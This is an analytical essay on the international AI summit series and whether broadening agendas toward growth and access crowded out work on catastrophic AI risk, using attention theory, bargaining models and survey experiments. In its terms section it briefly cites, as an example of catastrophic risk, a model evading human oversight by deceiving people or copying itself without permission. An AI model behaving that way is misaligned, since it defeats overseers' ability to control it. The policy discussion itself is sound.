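# Diplomatic attention and the shift of international AI agendas away from catastrophic risk

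## The AI summits and the claim that they moved away from safety

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence, each hosted by a different government. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the fifth will take place in Geneva in June 2027. The series began as a place to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. By the fourth meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subjects were economic growth, access to AI and its adoption. Observers largely agree that this change happened but disagree about its effect. Some think the newer subjects took time and political effort away from preventing catastrophes. Others think most governments will keep taking part only if the talks include what they care about, and that any lasting agreement on dangerous AI will need those governments.

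### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used a slightly wider definition that also included some specialised systems with similarly harmful capabilities.

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass harm from frontier AI through weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Ministers at the second summit, in Seoul, gave examples in a statement that the Australian government republished with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The examples included a model that helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The term excludes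 job losses and biased decisions, however serious.

Frontier security is international work meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents across borders, and verifying that states and companies keep their promises. It also includes setting risk thresholds, which are levels of danger that a model should not pass without extra safeguards.

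Interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules, standards and tests compatible without making them identical, is hard to classify. The leaders in Seoul wanted interoperability between "AI governance frameworks", which may be little more than a convenience for companies that sell in several markets. But the ministers there also wanted it between national safety bodies, and shared testing methods are part of frontier security.

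Diplomatic attention is the limited time of leaders, negotiators and officials, and the limited space in meetings and agreed texts. Agenda drift is a gradual change in the topics of a series of meetings that happens without a formal decision.

### The five summits

| Summit | Date | Host | Main document | Endorsers, with date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023); New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
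| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministers: 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-organiser | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 (11 February 2025); 61 (12 February 2025); 64 (undated) |
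| India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 88 (21 February 2026); 90 (24–26 February 2026); 91 (12 March 2026) |
| Geneva AI Summit | Planned for 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | None yet | None yet |

The signatory counts for Paris and New Delhi rose because governments joined after the closing sessions, and some sources also count organisations. On the last day in Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries. A day later, AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gave the French presidency's figure of 61. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, in the human resources magazine HRD, listed 64, including the Vatican and the African Union Commission.

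Reported totals for endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration range from 88 to 91, so a difference of one or two between counts means little. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public radio service News On AIR, gave a total of 88. The Indian IT minister described these as 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. In March, *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the US research institute Brookings, reported 91. The undated list on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

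Britain convened the Bletchley meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Six months later, the leaders in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to safety as linked goals. AI developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also voluntarily promised at Seoul to write frameworks for keeping the risks of their frontier systems tolerable. China had endorsed the Bletchley text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, recounts that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but signed again in Paris.

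The Paris summit had five workstreams, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025): public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and a combined one for trust, safety and security. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's statement. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives and politicians talk, identifies Paris as the decisive turn away from safety and the Seoul summit's addition of innovation to the agenda as an early sign.

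The organisers of the New Delhi summit divided its work into seven pillars, or "chakras", one of which was secure and trusted AI. The United States and China both endorsed the non-binding declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with plenty of investment and few binding commitments.

The meetings still covered safety. Brookings described a change in the "organizing frame" and pointed out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented a new International AI Safety Report in New Delhi. The drift may also not continue. The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the organisers have left the framework open enough to take in new developments, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). On 25 November 2026, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey wrote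 in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that Geneva should produce an international basis for handling extreme AI risks, like those already in place for nuclear energy and systemically important banks.

### The displacement claim

Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, said he worried that "this broadening leads to a dilution of what was started at Bletchley". The summit had seven working groups, and he thought a good consultant would advise the hosts to push one thing, or maybe two. Transformer reported his remarks in *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article that agrees with him. A similar worry had come up before the Paris summit, when the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on AI risk, asked France to preserve the summit as the place where all major governments, including China, discuss AI safety.

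The displacement claim is that broad AI agendas reduce the attention given to frontier security. Agenda drift alone does not establish it, since a subject can shrink for reasons that have nothing to do with its neighbours on the programme. In the form that would matter for policy, the claim needs four premises, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Diplomatic attention is limited.
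2. Broad agenda items use it up.
3. Frontier security loses more than other items do.
4. Something of value would otherwise have been agreed.

Diplomatic attention is limited. A head of government gives a summit a day or two, and a declaration that dozens of states must accept has room for only so many paragraphs. But the limit can change. The New Delhi summit lasted most of a week, and a ministry interested in two subjects can send two teams.

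It therefore matters whether the broad items take up the same people's time. A session on AI in farming, attended by officials from agriculture ministries, may take no time from the frontier negotiators. Topics are more likely to compete for space in the leaders' speeches and for the host's support in the last days of drafting. There is some sign that the breadth of the agenda caused difficulty in Paris. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, judged that the wide scope made consensus much harder to reach, though it also helped France attract investment.

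A crowded summit programme might reduce attention to every subject equally, but frontier security could be expected to lose more because fewer other forums deal with it. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argue in AIGI's *Spring Newsletter* that no other forum deals specifically with frontier AI, whereas the UN and other bodies already work on the technology's public benefits. This is a good argument, but it overstates how isolated the subject is, since an international network of government AI safety institutes can also work on it between summits. The Seoul summit also complicates the claim, because ministers there gave innovation and inclusivity their own chapters and still wrote detailed paragraphs on weapons and on models that escape oversight.

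The premise that the summits would otherwise have agreed on something of value is the hardest to test, because it concerns an agreement that nobody made. The best candidate is a set of risk thresholds. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify when a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats this as the agreed next step and the summits as the natural venue. If a narrower Paris summit would have produced those thresholds, the broad agenda prevented a valuable agreement. But the major powers might have refused them anyway, in which case the other subjects took no time that frontier security could have used. This is a serious possibility, since the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States totally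 rejects global governance of AI, although his government did sign the voluntary text.

### The participation claim

The participation claim is that broad AI agendas keep more states engaged and so eventually help frontier security. On this view, governments with no frontier developer at home care most about access to AI, and might send a junior official or nobody to a meeting about the dangers of other countries' models. Their ministers come when the programme includes skills, computing power and investment. There they also hear about catastrophic risk and get to know the people who work on it, so their governments are readier to join a security agreement when one becomes possible. Their membership matters because developers can move computing work and copies of models across borders, so a state outside the agreement could host what its members had forbidden.

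Each step of this could fail. Ministers might come for the investment and leave before the session on loss of control. An effective agreement might need only the handful of states that build frontier models or supply the chips. Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School asked Transformer what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country far behind in AI development. She and others propose splitting the summits into two tracks, with a small group for advanced AI and a larger one for public benefits.

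People who defended a broad agenda before the New Delhi summit made different arguments. Abhishek Singh, who heads the government's India AI Mission and was a lead organiser, called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive" and insisted that the safety of frontier models was still part of it. He also said that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley Park and that in two years "the worst has not come true". That last remark is a reason to give catastrophic risk less attention, but it does not support the idea that a broad agenda will reduce the risk.

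Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, came closer to the participation claim. Iliadis said that the AI safety field had done a poor job of bringing in the Global South, the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agreed that mainstream safety discussions had left out those countries' expertise and circumstances. Their complaint is about who takes part, and a long list of subjects is only one possible remedy. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, although that summit was about frontier AI. A long list of subjects also does not guarantee wide participation. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the organisers in New Delhi kept civil society groups out of the main discussions,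 at an event with 600,000 recorded participants.

A more modest argument for the summits is that even an unproductive meeting is worth holding because it keeps the series going. An expert on international governance, whom Transformer did not name, imagined that something bad might happen around 2029 and that governments would then be grateful to have a summit already on the calendar.

Both claims can be true, since the displacement claim is mostly about what governments fail to agree on now and the participation claim is about what they may agree on later. The dispute is then over which effect is larger and whether the later benefit will come in time.

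### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish the conditions under which either claim would hold. Models of limited attention specify when a new item must push out an old one. Bargaining models cover what political scientists call issue linkage, in which extra subjects make a deal easier because a government that loses on one can gain on another. Neither kind of model can show that its conditions held in Paris or New Delhi. Experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can raise people's concern about one subject and measure whether their concern about another falls. This bears on the premise that broad items use up attention, but survey respondents may not respond as delegations with instructions from their capitals would.

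The declarations are the most direct evidence on whether frontier security lost more attention than other subjects, since anyone can count the passages on each. However, they record only the space each subject received in agreed texts, not the time leaders spent on it. A word count also cannot distinguish a crowded agenda from a host who had lost interest. That requires the record of the hosts and the major powers. If a government had turned against safety commitments before anyone drew up the programme, the broad items did not push frontier security out, and a narrower programme might have achieved no more.

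The later history of the Seoul promises gives some evidence of what governments would otherwise have agreed. If the only promises that lapsed were those that depended on the next summit, that would support the displacement claim. If promises with their own staff and budget also lapsed, the cause was probably something else. Lists of participants and endorsers can show whether a broader agenda brings states in, which is the first step in the participation claim. They cannot show that those states will later accept obligations, because a state gives up little by signing a voluntary text.

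Many negotiations on other subjects are over, so one can compare what narrow and broad agendas achieved. The comparison is loose, because diplomats choose a narrow agenda partly when they already expect agreement. The diplomacy that followed the AI incidents of 2026 is closer to a direct test, because concern about frontier AI rose while a broad summit series was already in place. If the participation claim is right, governments should have used that series and the contacts they had made there. If they turned instead to small groups or bilateral talks, the years of broad meetings achieved less than their defenders hoped.

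## Theories of limited attention and of bargaining over several issues

The displacement claim draws on work in sociology and political science that treats attention as a scarce resource, and the participation claim draws on the economics of bargaining. Both bodies of theory long predate the AI summits. The work on attention deals mostly with news media, voters and the United States Congress, so not all of it applies to diplomacy.

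### Why attention may be scarce

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) modelled how problems gain and lose public attention. People discuss problems in many "public arenas", such as the news media, and each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can hold at once. Problems therefore compete for places and need sustained drama to keep them. An AI summit is such an arena, and its capacity depends on its sessions, speeches and paragraphs. However, the model does not assume that total attention is fixed. The arenas are connected, so a problem that becomes prominent in one can grow in others.

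Hilgartner and Bosk also thought that people deal first with problems that affect them directly and have only limited "surplus compassion" for the rest. If governments behave similarly, a country with high unemployment and no frontier developer will attend to AI's economic effects first. This would weaken the displacement claim, because such a country may never have given catastrophic risk much attention for other subjects to displace.

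In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) made the stronger claim that public attention is zero-sum, so one issue gains attention at the expense of another. A network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories. Cable channels had increased the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered, and the audience still had only 24 hours in a day. Even when pollsters let people name as many important problems as they liked, the average respondent named no more than four or five.

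Zhu tested the theory on the three issues that Americans most often called the country's most important problem between June 1990 and April 1991. These were the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. The data were 48 weeks of public opinion, estimated from 16 national polls, and counts of news reports in The New York Times and on three television networks. In the model, public concern about an issue changes from week to week as follows:

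ΔP = b Σ(M × Q) − c Σ(N × P)

P is the share of the public whose main concern is the issue, and M is the amount of news about it. Q and N are the same two quantities for a competing issue. All four values are from the previous week. M × Q represents people who switch to the issue because of news about it, and N × P represents people who switch away because of news about the competing issue. The constants b and c measure the strength of these two effects.

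The deficit and the war took attention from each other. News of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 shifted people's attention from the deficit to the war, the federal government shutdown in October shifted it back, and the later military build-up returned it to the war. The recession did not fit the theory, because news about the deficit or the war made people more worried about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters' speculation about economic damage. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive, but only the two between the deficit and the war were statistically significant.

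The exception matters for summits because it suggests that causally linked subjects can raise attention to each other. A session on AI in power grids might increase interest in cyberattacks, whereas a session on AI and film probably would not. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, wrote that it was still unsettled whether public issues mainly compete or cooperate.

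In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner apply the idea of scarce attention to governments. They begin with human short-term memory, which holds so little that people must deal with problems one after another. Organisations partly escape this limit by dividing the work, as a legislature does with its committees. But major policy changes usually need the president, Congress or the courts, which turn to any one subject only occasionally. Jonathan Lewallen, on the blog of the journal Policy & Politics (2026), uses the term "serial shift" for the move from handling many issues at once to deciding on one. The same shift happens at summits when the work of several groups has to fit into a single declaration.

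Jones and Baumgartner also describe a crowding effect, in which governments may act on a warning when they face few other problems but fail to act on the same warning when they face many. Governments can therefore neglect a problem without ever deciding that it is unimportant, and agenda drift caused by limited attention would look like this.

Neglected problems get worse until governments notice them and make large corrections. Jones and Baumgartner call the resulting pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. In a companion article, *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), they used a simulation to show what this pattern looks like in data. They generated 10,000 random values for each of five indicators of a problem and made the size of the policy response depend on all five. When the indicators had equal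 weight, the responses followed a bell curve. When one indicator had 80 per cent of the weight, there were many more tiny responses and many more extreme ones. The distribution of annual changes in US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 had this second shape.

The authors acknowledge that they have no mathematical theorem linking uneven attention to such jumps. Rules that let opponents block decisions can also add to the jumps, so the shape alone does not prove that scarce attention caused them.

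If the theory does apply to summits, frontier security could keep its place on the agenda for several meetings and then lose it in one. If Paris was the decisive turn away from safety, it was a change of this kind. The subject could also return abruptly after a shock.

### Measurements from international bodies

Most evidence for punctuated equilibrium came from national governments until Lundgren, Squatrito and Tallberg (2017) looked for it in international organisations. *Stability and change in international policy-making* covers the African Union, the European Union, the Organization of American States, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and the United Nations from 1980 to 2015. They found long periods of stability and short periods of dramatic change in all five.

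In an earlier draft with the same title, Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues (2016) used a program to sort 18,523 resolutions, decisions and directives into 16 topics by keyword. They then calculated each topic's share of the year's output and how much that share changed from one year to the next. They described these changes using L-kurtosis, which is higher when more of the changes are very small or very large. L-kurtosis is 0.123 for a bell curve, and they found 0.228 for the EU and 0.355 for the UN General Assembly. Earlier research had found values between 0.25 and 0.29 for bills and laws in Denmark, Belgium and the United States.

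The researchers expected more abrupt change where decisions are harder to make. They ranked the organisations by how many members they have, how many must agree, and how much the members differ in wealth, size and political system. The EU had the lowest total and the UN the highest, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the L-kurtosis scores. Five organisations are very few for such a comparison, but the published article also found that the difficulty of deciding helped explain changes within organisations over time. *The calm before the storm* (Joly, 2022) extended the theory to foreign policy and found a similar pattern in troop deployments, foreign aid and trade.

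The participation claim has to allow for this drawback of wide membership. A summit of 90 governments that works by consensus would be near the UN's end of the ranking. If the pattern holds there, a subject that has lost its place on the agenda will be hard to restore until something forces the members to act.

The draft also finds that the total number of decisions and each topic's share of them can change independently. At the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation in the 1980s and in the EU between 1995 and 2005, the total rose or fell while the shares stayed roughly the same. Elsewhere the shares changed sharply, as when security nearly disappeared from the agenda of the Organization of American States and labour issues suddenly grew at the African Union after 2005.

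These figures count decisions, and renewing a resolution every year takes less work than drafting a new one. Lundgren and colleagues also deliberately excluded bodies that put all their decisions into one communiqué, which is close to what the AI summits do. Their study shows that international agendas can change abruptly, but it is weak evidence about how often a summit's agenda will.

Environmental treaties give a more direct measure of negotiators' time. Muñoz, Thrasher and Najam (2009), in *Measuring the Negotiation Burden of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, studied ten leading treaties between 1992 and 2007. The treaty bodies' most important meetings took up 1,626 days in all, according to *Pardee Researchers Publish Paper in Global Environmental Politics*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, the Pardee Center. The load grew at first and then levelled off at around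 115 meeting days and 185 decisions a year. The secretariats' budgets meanwhile rose from $8.18 million to $75.83 million.

Governments spent more time on the environment after 1992, but that time then levelled off, even though the secretariats had about nine times as much money at the end of the period as at the start. Negotiators may have reached the limit of what they could attend, or the treaties may have matured and needed fewer new rules, which is how the authors describe the levelling off. Either way, the initial increase contradicts a strict version of the zero-sum theory, in which total attention never changes.

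The burden also differs greatly between countries. One official who attended all of those meetings would spend 115 days a year in them, not counting travel and preparation. A rich country can send a different team to each. Klöck and Castro (2022) point out that delegation size partly reflects how much a government cares about a subject, but that poorer countries cannot afford to send more people. Small delegations make up for some of this by forming coalitions with like-minded states.

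Poorer states are the least able to follow seven subjects at once, which is a problem for the claim that broad agendas attract them. A delegation of two would have to rely on its allies to follow most of the subjects.

### When a broader agenda reduces attention to security

The condition for displacement fits in a short formula. Let T be the total diplomatic attention that a meeting receives, measured for instance in hours of work, and let s be the share that goes to frontier security. The attention that security receives is then

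A = s × T

A broader agenda usually lowers security's share of attention (s), but it may raise total attention (T) by bringing in more states and ministries and adding days of talks. Security loses attention only if s falls by a larger factor than T rises. If T doubles, for example, s must fall below half its old value for security to lose attention.

The amounts in the table are invented. The share of one seventh is based on the seven pillars of the New Delhi summit, assuming for simplicity that each received equal attention.

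| Meeting | Total attention (T) | Security's share (s) | Attention to security (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Broad, total grows fivefold | 500 | 1/7 | about 71 |
| Broad, total grows tenfold | 1,000 | 1/7 | about 143 |

Security has the same share of attention at both broad meetings, but compared with the narrow meeting, the amount it receives is about a fifth lower at one and more than half higher at the other. At that share, security receives as much attention as at the narrow meeting when total attention is 630. A fall in security's share of a programme or declaration is therefore not enough to show displacement, and a large attendance does not show that security gained attention.

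The formula also does not specify where the new attention came from. Suppose the organisers of the narrow meeting add a trade fair that attracts 400 units of attention from companies and economics ministries. Security's share falls from 90 to 18 per cent, but it still receives 90 units, because nobody who worked on it has stopped. If the fair's visitors spend 5 per cent of their time on security, it gains 20 units, as defenders of broad summits hope. If the organisers instead move a third of the security staff to the fair, security loses 30 units, as critics of such summits fear.

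A government can send more officials to a summit, but it has only one leader. Suppose each leader spends ten hours on a summit. If 28 leaders spend nine of those hours on security, it receives 252 hours in total. If 90 leaders divide their time equally among seven subjects, including security, it receives about 129 hours, even though more than three times as many leaders attend. Officials could still spend much more time on security at the larger summit, so the displacement claim could be true of leaders but not of their staff.

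More hours do not always bring an agreement closer. Drafting a risk threshold takes a small group that can work on the same text for days, and the same hours spread over 90 delegations might produce only speeches. But an agreement among a few experts is of little use if the governments that must carry it out have never discussed it.

### How an extra subject can make a deal possible

In bargaining theory, a new subject can give governments something to trade, whereas theories of attention treat it only as a burden or a distraction. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known proposals for issue linkage looked like attempts by a country dominant in one area to extend its leverage to another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they added that two governments may also link issues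 so that each can give up something it values less for something it values more.

In a simple example, state N has frontier AI developers and state S has none. N wants common rules for testing models. The rules are worth 5 to N, partly because developers could no longer avoid them by moving to S. They are worth −1 to S, which would have to train inspectors and wait longer for new models. S wants access to computing power, which is worth 4 to S and −2 to N.

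| Subject | Value to N | Value to S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules alone | +5 | −1 | S refuses |
| Access to computing alone | −2 | +4 | N refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | Both accept |
| Both, plus a third subject worth −4 to N and +1 to S | −1 | +4 | N refuses |

Each proposal fails on its own because one state would lose from it, but the package leaves both better off. N could in principle pay S to accept the testing rules, but governments seldom make such payments to each other, so computing power takes the place of money.

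The third subject might be a duty on N's companies to hand over trade secrets that S could make little use of. Including it leads N to refuse the deal, even though S gains from it. The obvious remedy is to drop it, and S should agree, because a deal worth 3 is better for S than no deal. Dropping a subject may be harder at a summit, where the host chooses the programme and many governments add subjects of their own. A subject can also block a deal when S gains more from it than N loses. If the trade secrets were worth 6 to S, the larger package would create more total value than the smaller one, but N would still lose from it and would refuse unless S offered something more.

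Linkage can be an exchange or a threat, depending on the starting point. If S already buys computing power freely and N threatens to stop the sales unless S accepts testing, the negotiation covers the same two subjects, but S ends up 1 worse off than before the talks. S might sign anyway, but it would have good reason to look for another supplier and avoid future meetings. Linkage supports the participation claim only when it leaves S better off.

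Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, credit the pioneering work on linkage to Tollison and Willett and to the negotiation scholar James Sebenius. Sebenius's 1983 article, *Negotiation Arithmetic*, is subtitled "adding and subtracting issues and parties", and subtracting can be as useful as adding. Carraro and Marchiori note that both works emphasised the higher transaction costs of linked negotiations, meaning that governments spend more time and effort reaching an agreement.

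Limited attention enters the bargaining model through the officials' time that each subject takes up. Suppose every subject takes up time worth 1 to each state. The package of testing and computing is then worth 1 to each state instead of 3. Adding a third subject that is worth nothing to either state would reduce that to zero, and a fourth such subject would leave both worse off than if they had not negotiated. Too many subjects can therefore prevent an agreement even if no government objects to any of them.

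Governments can also choose different partners for different subjects. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2000) models countries that can do this and examines a tie-in rule, under which every agreement must cover several subjects. In the example, N might agree on testing with another state that has frontier developers and leave S out. N would prefer this smaller agreement if it were worth 4 to N, since the package gives N only 3. If the smaller agreement were worth only 2, because developers could easily escape to S, N would do better to include S and provide the computing power. The case for splitting the summits into two tracks depends on which of these two values is closer to the truth.

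Linkage also requires an exchange, in which each side's concession depends on the other's. Some treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, contain such exchanges, but a declaration that lists testing in one paragraph and access in another does not. If each of seven working groups writes a separate voluntary document, a state can support the one on computing and ignore the one on safety. The agenda then has the drawbacks of breadth but contains no bargain. N might also fail to deliver the computing power after S has accepted the rules, so the deal needs some way to hold both states to it.

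Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal conjectured in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that institutions with more members cover a wider range of issues. More members usually have more varied interests, so they can make more trades. The 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 form 378 possible pairs, while 90 countries form 4,005. If the conjecture applies to the summits, a longer agenda is a normal result of having more participants and doesn't necessarily mean that governments lost interest in security.

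The summits added members and subjects over the same period, as the conjecture predicts. But the subjects may have attracted the members, or the hosts may have wanted both for other reasons. The conjecture also concerns how governments design institutions and does not guarantee that those institutions will work well. Each new member adds possible trades, but it can also block decisions that need consensus.

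### Where the two theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly on what would happen if organisers shortened the programme. If limited attention is the main problem, the same governments should agree on more about security once they have fewer other topics to discuss. If linkage is what keeps governments in the talks, those like S should become less willing to accept testing rules, and some should stop coming. A narrow meeting that kept its members and produced stronger commitments would be good evidence for the displacement claim.

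The two theories also explain a weak security text differently. Under limited attention, a passage can end up vague or postponed because negotiators ran out of time, even if no government opposed it. In the bargaining model, a passage is weak because some government objected to it and received nothing in return. Drafts and negotiators' accounts could show which happened, and whether concessions came in pairs, with one side softening its position on access when the other moved on testing. Limited attention gives no reason to expect such pairs.

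A serious AI incident would at first be less useful for telling the two theories apart, because both allow for a quick agreement on security alone. Under limited attention, the incident pushes other subjects aside. In the bargaining model, it can make testing valuable to S in its own right, perhaps changing −1 to +2, so that N no longer has to offer computing power in return. Later, the outcomes should differ. If attention is limited, governments may turn to another crisis as soon as one arrives, even if the danger from AI is as great as before. In the bargaining model, a government that now expects to gain from testing should continue to support it.

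## Experiments on whether one concern crowds out another

Some critics of warnings about human extinction make an argument like the displacement claim, but in reverse. They argue that these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates this argument into two steps, that talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the future and that this focus keeps them from dealing with present harms. The paper concludes that the evidence mostly fails to support the argument, partly because policymakers have not ignored current harms.

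### How headlines about AI change people's concerns

The main experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they tested whether news about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results, so it overlaps with catastrophic AI risk.

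The researchers ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

Each study had three main treatment groups and a control group. Each treatment group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same style.

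Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

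The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, in points on each scale. A P-value is the probability of an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. The adjusted values account for the number of hypotheses, 69 of which the researchers registered in advance. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
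|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
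| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate risks were increases, although only one was statistically significant.

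The exception was the second study, where participants who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed the threshold for significance, and the third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P-value was 0.45, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is hard to reconcile with its results. But the two studies differed. Half of the second study's participants were British, and everyone in that study rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third study rated all of them.

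The treatment was also mild. Five headlines raised ratings of existential risk by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, so there was little new concern to crowd out others. Months of speeches and investment announcements before a summit might have a larger effect. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

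### What carries over to the summits

The experiments count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that raising one concern lowers the others. They therefore weaken the displacement claim to the extent that it depends on what people worry about.

News about existential harms did not reduce concern about immediate ones, but news about immediate harms may still reduce concern about existential ones. In the third study, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. Concern about existential harms was therefore weaker and might be easier to reduce.

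Many of the subjects added at the summits are benefits, such as growth and access to AI. News about benefits could reduce concern about catastrophe by persuading people that AI is safe, even if the two subjects never compete for attention. The group that read about benefits could help test this, because its members also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi chart those ratings for the third study, but their test of distraction covers only the existential-risk headlines. The data are online, so other researchers could compare the benefits group with the control group, which would address the question about the summits more directly.

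### Worry and attention during other crises

Research on climate change has addressed the same question for longer. The psychologist Elke Weber set out the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one risk means less about others. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) cites as evidence an experiment that she and two colleagues ran on farmers in Argentina.

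The farmers made the same decisions about crops in two scenarios and rated four worries from 0 to 10: politics, the weather and climate, the prices of farm supplies, and crop prices. One scenario included a forecast of a bad season, which made the farmers more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

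The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test because it gave almost everyone a new worry at about the same time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. Their rating of its seriousness for their own families, the fourth measure, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55 per cent considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, compared with 33 per cent for COVID-19.

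However, people paid less attention to climate change. Among almost 124 million tweets collected from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020.

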